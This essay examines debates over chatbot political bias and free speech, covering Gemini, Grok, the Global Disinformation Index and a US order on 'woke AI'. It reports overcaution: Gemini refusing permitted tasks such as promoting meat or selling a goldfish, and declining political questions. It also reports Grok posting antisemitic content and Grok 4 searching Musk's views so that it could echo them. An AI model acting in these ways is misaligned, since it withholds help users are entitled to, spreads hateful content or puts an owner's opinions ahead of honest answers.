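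Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, at first thought the most charitable explanation was that Google was afraid of bad press, which he called "abject timidity". Gemini's written answers changed his mind. The chatbot would not help to promote meat or sell a goldfish, and it struggled to say whether Hitler had done more harm than the repeal of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Thompson reasoned that a timid company would be unlikely to volunteer such opinions. He concluded that the cause was a culture in which employees felt entitled to tell users what to believe, and that Google should remove those employees and the managers who had indulged them, including Pichai. Kahn (2024) reported in *What Google’s ‘woke’ AI image controversy says about AI—and about Google* that other critics also wanted Pichai gone.

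Thompson's argument is stronger than UnHerd's in one respect, because it addresses evidence that Google's explanation leaves out. Raghavan warned that Gemini's text could be unreliable on "hot-button topics" but explained only what had gone wrong with its pictures, and a rule for varying the faces in pictures can't have made the chatbot equivocate about Hitler. But excessive caution could explain more of the written answers than Thompson allows. A model that Google had trained never to take sides on sensitive comparisons would also answer "difficult to say" when given an absurd one. Gemini's refusal to promote meat, however, fits the cultural explanation better.

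Some former employees also blamed the culture. Mind Matters (2024) reprints part of a report from The Free press, an American news site, that quotes an unnamed former researcher at Google Brain, the company's old AI laboratory. The researcher called the model "just a reflection of the people who trained it". This supports UnHerd's general suspicion but not its choice of culprits, since the people who train models are mostly engineers and researchers. Thompson also cites a leaked video in which Google executives lamented the result of the 2016 election. Google replied that those were personal views that had never influenced its products. UnHerd's article mentions old tweets in which Jack Krawczyk, who led work on the Gemini product, attacked white privilege. This material shows that progressive opinions were common among influential people at Google, but not that anyone acted on them when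 tuning the image feature.

Chau's analysis in From the New World supports UnHerd's point about regulators, reporting "a direct connection" between Google's technical paper on Gemini and President Biden's executive order on AI. This makes it plausible that Google was thinking about the federal government, although a company can follow government guidance without fearing congressional hearings. If Google did fear Congress, it prepared for the wrong complaint, since House Republicans mocked the pictures within days. In July 2025, President Trump's order on "woke AI" used them as an example.

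UnHerd's article doesn't discuss haste, which explains the lack of testing at least as well as culture does. The release of ChatGPT had set off a race among the large technology companies, and Google was behind. Most of the changes Pichai promised, such as better launch procedures and more attempts to break the product before release, are what a company does after releasing something too early. But haste can't explain the direction of the error. A rushed team with different assumptions might have left the model's tendency to depict white people by default uncorrected and caused a different scandal. Most likely, the people responsible worried much more about one kind of bias than the other and had too little time to find out what their remedy did.

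Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) argues that the behaviour was no accident because Google had "deliberately engineered" it. Google did admit to pushing for variety, but that doesn't mean it wanted images of black Nazis, which embarrassed the company and offended many people.

Critics who defended Google's aim tended to fault its method. GZERO Media's *AI doesn’t understand race* treats most of the outrage as bad faith, but historical accuracy as a real problem without an easy solution. One deeper remedy is to change the images used to train a model. Adobe had paid photographers to take thousands of photos for its own generator, Firefly. That costs far more than adding a few words to a user's request, which helps explain why Google and OpenAI chose the latter.

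*AI failure in the Google Gemini Controversy* (Nieto McAvoy and Kidd, 2025) analyses international press coverage and finds responses ranging from indignation to enthusiasm. It offers a more unusual defence of the pictures, proposing that they could count as "epistemic disobedience", a productive challenge to accepted ways of depicting the past. That defence might suit an artwork, but people who ask for a picture of the Founding Fathers usually do not want a challenge, and it does little to explain why Google's system produced one.

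### Gemini after the pause

UnHerd's contributor ended by predicting that Google would revise its rules to make Gemini "less grotesque in its bias", leaving a product that "judges you morally", refuses tasks it doesn't like and draws people in the style of Soviet socialist realism. A month later, Franklin (2024) predicted in *The tech overlords want to reshape reality* that the next Gemini would have the same biases, "displayed more subtly", and that they would spread to web searches and YouTube.

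Pichai had hoped to relaunch the feature within weeks, but it took six months. Pictures of people returned in August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, and Google offered them first to paying customers using English, according to its *New in Gemini*. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, Google said it had made technical improvements and tested the product more thoroughly. The new version would not draw children, gory or sexual scenes, or photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, as Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* also reported. Google promised users that "you remain in control of the creative process", but none of these limits concerned race, and it did not explain how Gemini would decide when to vary the people in a picture.

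The first half of UnHerd's prediction was right, though it was a fairly safe prediction. No scandal over Gemini's historical pictures as large as the one in February 2024 seems to have followed. But that is weak evidence about how Gemini draws a pope or a Viking in 2026. Systematic tests of its historical images would be far more useful than either side's screenshots.

The evidence for the second half comes from text and is mixed. Gemini still declines some political tasks. It refused nearly every vote in the Swiss referendum experiment of 2026. That Privacy Guy's *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world* (2026) describes having to press Gemini repeatedly in June of that year before it would name the person who most endangered world peace, but complains that it was protecting the guilty man, not that it was preaching. The Washington Post's test of the same month found that Gemini gave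 both sides of political questions far more consistently than ChatGPT did. That counts against Franklin's forecast of the same biases in a subtler form, and suggests that Google's main response to political controversy has been to avoid taking a position.

An episode in August 2026 is closer to what UnHerd and Franklin expected. Users who typed "I am alone with a white person" into Google got advice about staying safe, while those who typed the same sentence about a black person were reminded not to be prejudiced. In *Is Google Gemini Racist, Anti-Racist or Just Dumb?*, Sexton (2026) attributes the answers to Gemini and suspects that naming a minority triggered an anti-racism rule that overrode the safety advice, while naming white people did not. In 2024 Raghavan had stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Search and had recommended Search for reliable information. The uneven answers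 in 2026 appeared in Google's search box, so Franklin was right that Gemini would reach Search, though not about the "agitprop" it would bring.

Sexton's explanation is only a guess, but the pattern resembles the refusals of 2024: Gemini treats two sentences that differ by one word differently because only one of the groups named triggers a rule. Most of the offending answers had changed within a day, but when Sexton tried "I am alone with a Terf", using a hostile term for feminists who do not accept trans women as women, Gemini still advised leaving the room if the user felt unsafe. Google had also corrected the answer about Stalin quickly. Such fixes can correct a widely mocked answer without changing the rule that produced it.

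## How UnHerd connected chatbot rules to free speech and values

UnHerd was disputing other companies' content rules before ChatGPT was released. In February 2021, Facebook put a misinformation label on an UnHerd article by Ian Birrell, an investigative reporter who had been writing about the origins of Covid-19. Facebook removed the label the next day and apologised for "a mistake on our part", according to an update to an article by Sayers (2021).

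### Facebook and the lab leak

Sayers returned to the subject that May, after Facebook made two announcements on the same day. It would stop removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made, and it would reduce the reach of every post by users who repeatedly shared material its fact-checkers had marked down. In *How Facebook censored the lab leak theory*, Sayers (2021) objected that a company which had just got a live scientific question wrong was extending its power over such questions. He wrote that a government that made a similar mistake would face an inquiry and calls for resignations, but that Facebook answered to nobody and users might never learn it was hiding their posts.

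Sayers argued more broadly that the truth in science and politics keeps changing, so it is an "epistemological fantasy" to think that censorship can determine it. He still accepted removing direct incitement to violence and saw a case for restricting "outlandish medical quackery". He opposed making social networks liable as publishers, because fear of lawsuits would lead them to censor more.

In his essay, which does not mention AI, Sayers overstated Facebook's admission. He wrote that Facebook now believed it had wrongly censored millions of posts, but the company had only changed its policy "in light of ongoing investigations". The 50 million warnings he cited covered Covid-19 in general, not just the laboratory theory. His objection to ruling on an open question doesn't depend on those numbers.

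### The Global Disinformation Index

Sayers's second essay on the subject, *Inside the disinformation industry* (2024), concerned UnHerd's own income. He wrote that UnHerd earned between 2 and 6 per cent of the normal advertising revenue for an audience of its size. In evidence to the House of Lords, published in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The future of news* (2024), he said that UnHerd first took advertisements in 2023, and that three agencies in turn expected it to do well, but each time it earned a tiny fraction of their forecasts.

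The cause was indirect, because UnHerd's agency relied on Grapeshot, an Oracle product that automatically chose suitable websites for each advertising campaign. Grapeshot took data about "brand safety" from the Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit that Clare Melford and Daniel Rogers founded in 2018 to stop advertising money from funding disinformation. The Index kept a "dynamic exclusion list" of risky sites, and Grapeshot sent very few advertisements to sites with poor ratings. In a presentation, the Global Disinformation Index (2022) said it analysed about a million pieces of content a day and had 2,400 sites on the list.

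In January 2024, after UnHerd repeatedly asked for an explanation, the Index replied that the rating would stand because the site "continues to have anti-LGBTQI+ narratives". According to Press Gazette, the Index cited articles by Kathleen Stock, Julie Bindel and Debbie Hayton, all critics of the idea that people can change sex or should be able to declare their own legal sex. In the passages Sayers and Press Gazette quote from its messages, the Index does not say the articles contain factual errors.

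Sayers blamed a change in how the Index defined disinformation. Its 2018 definition was "deliberately false content, designed to deceive", but it later included "adversarial narratives", which may be true but set people against each other. Melford defended the wider definition in a 2021 talk, saying that "something can be factually accurate but still extremely harmful". That seems to conflict with the Index's own rules, which, according to Press Gazette, require an "intent to mislead". Sayers also noted that a rival agency, NewsGuard, gave UnHerd 92.5 per cent for trust and The New York Times 87.5. He took this as proof that such ratings are arbitrary, though the two agencies may have been measuring different things.

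The Index replies that it informs advertisers and leaves the choice to them. Melford (2026), in *Giving Advertisers Choice is Free Market Capitalism, not Censorship*, adds that advertisers have free speech rights too and that the Index has "no power to take down content". This is a reasonable answer to the charge of censorship, because no brand has to advertise with UnHerd. But Melford assumes "a fully informed transaction", and a brand that uses Grapeshot to avoid disinformation may not know that it is also avoiding feminist arguments about sex. The Index's 2022 presentation also offered the list to search engines so that they could "defund and downrank" sites, which goes well beyond helping a brand decide where to advertise.

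Sayers told the Lords that the British government was paying for the Index "right now", but this was probably out of date. The Foreign Office had given it £2.6 million since 2019, but David Cameron, then foreign secretary, replied that his department had not funded it since 2023, according to Mediaite's *UK Government Pulls Plug On Funding For Global Disinformation Index*. Oracle had announced that it was ending its relationship with the Index, as the Washington Examiner's *Disinformation Inc* reported, yet UnHerd found Grapeshot still using the ratings. Oracle left the advertising business in 2024, according to VideoWeek (2024).

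Official opinion later moved towards Sayers's view. UnHerd (2024) wrote in November that a House of Lords report had called for a review of such agencies and warned of "mission creep". The US government went much further in December 2025, barring Melford from the country and accusing the Index of promoting the blacklisting of American speech. A spokesperson for the Index told Fortune (2025) that the ban was "an egregious act of government censorship". The Index had the better argument on that point, because its ratings, whatever their faults, are opinions about websites, and the government was punishing Melford for them.

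Sayers's 2024 essay discusses AI only as a tool. He quotes Melford explaining that the Index rates most sites automatically, with a separate machine-learning classifier for each type of narrative. He also says that Rogers's previous company used AI to search the internet for illicit uses of sensitive data. He does not mention chatbots, although Google had paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people less than two months earlier.

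Melford herself connected content ratings with chatbots, writing in 2026 that public trust in AI companies would depend on "quality measurements of the content used for training their models". If a company chose its training text by ratings like the Index's, its models would learn less from UnHerd and similar sites, and users could not easily tell. Melford does not name any company that does this.

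### Bostrom on steering an AI system

Florence Read asked Bostrom about AI and free speech in UnHerd's November 2023 interview. She said AI systems had in some cases been "effectively censoring information" or filtering what was available on a platform, and asked whether some of them had a "totalitarian impulse" built in.

Bostrom talked mainly about surveillance. Governments can already collect phone calls and social media posts, he said, but they can't do much with them because an analyst has to read each suspect's messages. AI could assess everybody's political opinions at once. A government could then send each citizen a personalised persuasive message, combine what it knew with facial recognition and card payments, and perhaps make itself impossible to overthrow. This danger differs from the one Read raised, because a state that reads everything can punish people for what they write,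 while a chatbot's refusal still leaves them free to write it themselves.

Read then asked whether building an ethical code into AI would reduce the risks. Bostrom replied that steering a system towards any chosen goal is a hard technical problem, and that choosing the goal is a separate question.

Complaints about biased chatbots often fail to distinguish between a model that doesn't do what its developer intended and a developer whose intentions the critic rejects. Google wanted variety in Gemini's pictures but did not want black Nazis, so those pictures were a failure of steering that better engineering and testing could have prevented. If a company instead told its raters to prefer left-leaning answers about tax, and the model learned to give them, the steering would have worked. The critic's complaint would then be about the goal or who chose it. Better alignment techniques would not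 satisfy that critic, because they would make it easier for a company or a government to get exactly the politics it wanted.

When Read asked how people who disagree so deeply could agree on principles, Bostrom suggested affirming, "even if it's toothless", that AI should benefit all sentient life. Most people could accept that principle, but it doesn't help a company decide what its chatbot should say about immigration.

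UnHerd titled its video interview with Bostrom "Nick Bostrom: How AI Will Lead to Tyranny". In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the title because Bostrom had raised tyranny only as a possibility. Mowshowitz estimated that about the first 80 per cent of the conversation concerned existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The title is partly defensible because Bostrom told Read that a permanent surveillance dystopia could count as such a catastrophe, but he never said that AI "will" produce one.

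Some enthusiasts for faster AI development drew the opposite lesson. One social media post, which the economist Tyler Cowen linked to, said that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk and now feared that a frightened public would crush the technology. Mowshowitz calls this "highly misleading". Bostrom had said that a permanent ban was unlikely, though more likely than a year earlier, and that people should still worry slightly more than they did. He did answer "Yeah" when Read asked whether he regretted his focus on risk, but UnHerd's written transcript omits that exchange.

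### Harrington on Grok

Musk had promised that Grok would be "maximally truth-seeking". In July 2025 it called itself "MechaHitler", repeated antisemitic claims and blamed Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, for Jeffrey Epstein's death. In UnHerd (2025), Mary Harrington tried to explain the failure while Grok was still unable to reply to posts.

Harrington thought Musk had treated truth as something a clever enough algorithm would find given enough data. But she argued that much of what people write online is false, and some of it is "best read poetically, or not at all". Telling the difference takes judgment, which in her view requires consciousness and an awareness of context. Machines can only recognise patterns, she argued, so companies later add "filters" as a substitute for judgment, and these distort the patterns, as in Gemini's images of black Nazis. She concluded that imposing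 political sensitivities on such a system is "actively harmful" to how well it works.

xAI published its explanation three days later. It blamed an update to code that was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. Besides the line about not being afraid to offend, the statement that Willison reproduced blames an instruction to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering, and another to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. On a site with plenty of antisemitic posts, matching their tone is a recipe for more of them.

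If that account is right, a lack of judgment can't be the whole explanation. Grok was no more conscious the week before, and a few sentences of its instructions had changed while the underlying model had not. Those sentences were hardly "political sensitivities", since one encouraged Grok to offend. The episode does support a broader version of Harrington's point, which is that crude instructions from above can have effects nobody wanted, whichever political side they favour.

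xAI also had an interest in this explanation, because a stray piece of old code is less embarrassing than a badly trained model. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that over the 4 July holiday weekend xAI had added a public instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek thinks Grok's training probably played a part too, which is plausible: an instruction can only bring out what a model has learned to write.

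Some of the best evidence for Harrington's view of data appeared after her article. According to Willison (2025), xAI admitted that when users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". The extra information made the answer worse because the system did not recognise the meme as a joke.

Her claim that constraints damage machine intelligence is too sweeping, though. Fine-tuning is also a constraint, and the base models Rozado tested, which lacked it, often failed to answer.

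### Balanced answers or rival chatbots

Rozado argued in UnHerd that AI systems should state scientifically valid information, but mostly stay agnostic or offer balanced sources on questions where "a variety of legitimate human opinions exists." Deciding which questions are contested is difficult. Facebook, for example, wrongly treated the laboratory theory of Covid-19 as a settled question for months. Still, Gemini's answers in The Washington Post's 2026 test suggest that Rozado's approach is practical.

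Although Rozado had made a right-leaning model, he warned in the article that companies and political bodies would be tempted to tune chatbots to suit their own agendas, and that users would drift towards whichever one agreed with them, making society more polarised. He offered no evidence that this had begun to happen.

Musk nevertheless built a rival, Grok. In a post of 13 July 2025 that Maginative reproduces, he complained of a "vast mountain" of left-wing rubbish on the internet and a much smaller right-wing one, and added, "The right doesn't write very much!" His explanation is a cruder version of Rozado's early guess about training text, and it would help explain why Grok still leaned left in the Post's test.

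Competition at least means that no single company sets the values of every chatbot. But Musk's chatbot is a poor remedy for political bias if it looks up its owner's opinions before giving its own. According to the statement that Willison reported, when asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic so that it could align itself with the company. xAI said it had changed the instructions to reduce this.

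### The US order on "woke AI"

Two weeks after Harrington's article, on 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* summarises:

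- Truth-seeking: models must be truthful, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas like DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

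Contracts must make companies liable for certain costs if an agency ends the contract because a model breaks these rules. The order also allows for technical limits and permits exceptions for national security systems, according to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025).

Because the neutrality rule includes the word "intentionally", a company would break it by secretly telling its chatbot to favour one party, but apparently not if the model had picked up that lean from its training text, even if the answers were identical. The rule also exempts judgments that users can see, so companies could comply by publishing their instructions. That would be useful whatever one thinks of DEI, because outsiders could then check some of what UnHerd's writers had to guess.

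The budget office's memorandum M-26-04 gave the guidance the order required. It is unclear whether any agency has rejected a model or cancelled a contract on these grounds. The order has had no obvious effect on what the public sees, since ChatGPT's model still leaned left in the Post's test eleven months later. That lean would not necessarily violate the order, which covers only government purchases. UnHerd seems not to have published an article about the order, which is surprising given how early it took up the complaint.

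Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) argues that the order itself threatens free speech. It says the terms are so vague that developers will have to guess what the president considers "woke", and that this will burden small companies most. The White House does define neutrality, so the rule is not quite as vague as Brookings suggests. But the order names only one side's ideas as dogma, which invites suspicion that officials will enforce it against only that side. Still, the government may decide what to buy, as any customer may, and the order does not forbid companies to sell a left-leaning chatbot to everybody else.

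That defence does not cover what Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, did the same month, because he was not buying anything. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last of the five most recent presidents on antisemitism, an answer he said disregarded "objective historical facts". Under Rozado's rule a chatbot probably shouldn't have given a single ranking, since people disagree about how to judge presidents. But Bailey threatened OpenAI with an investigation over what its chatbot told the public.

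In *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, FIRE, an American free-speech group, calls such pressure censorship. FIRE notes that Bailey earlier represented Missouri in a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19. It proposes a law requiring federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about moderating content.
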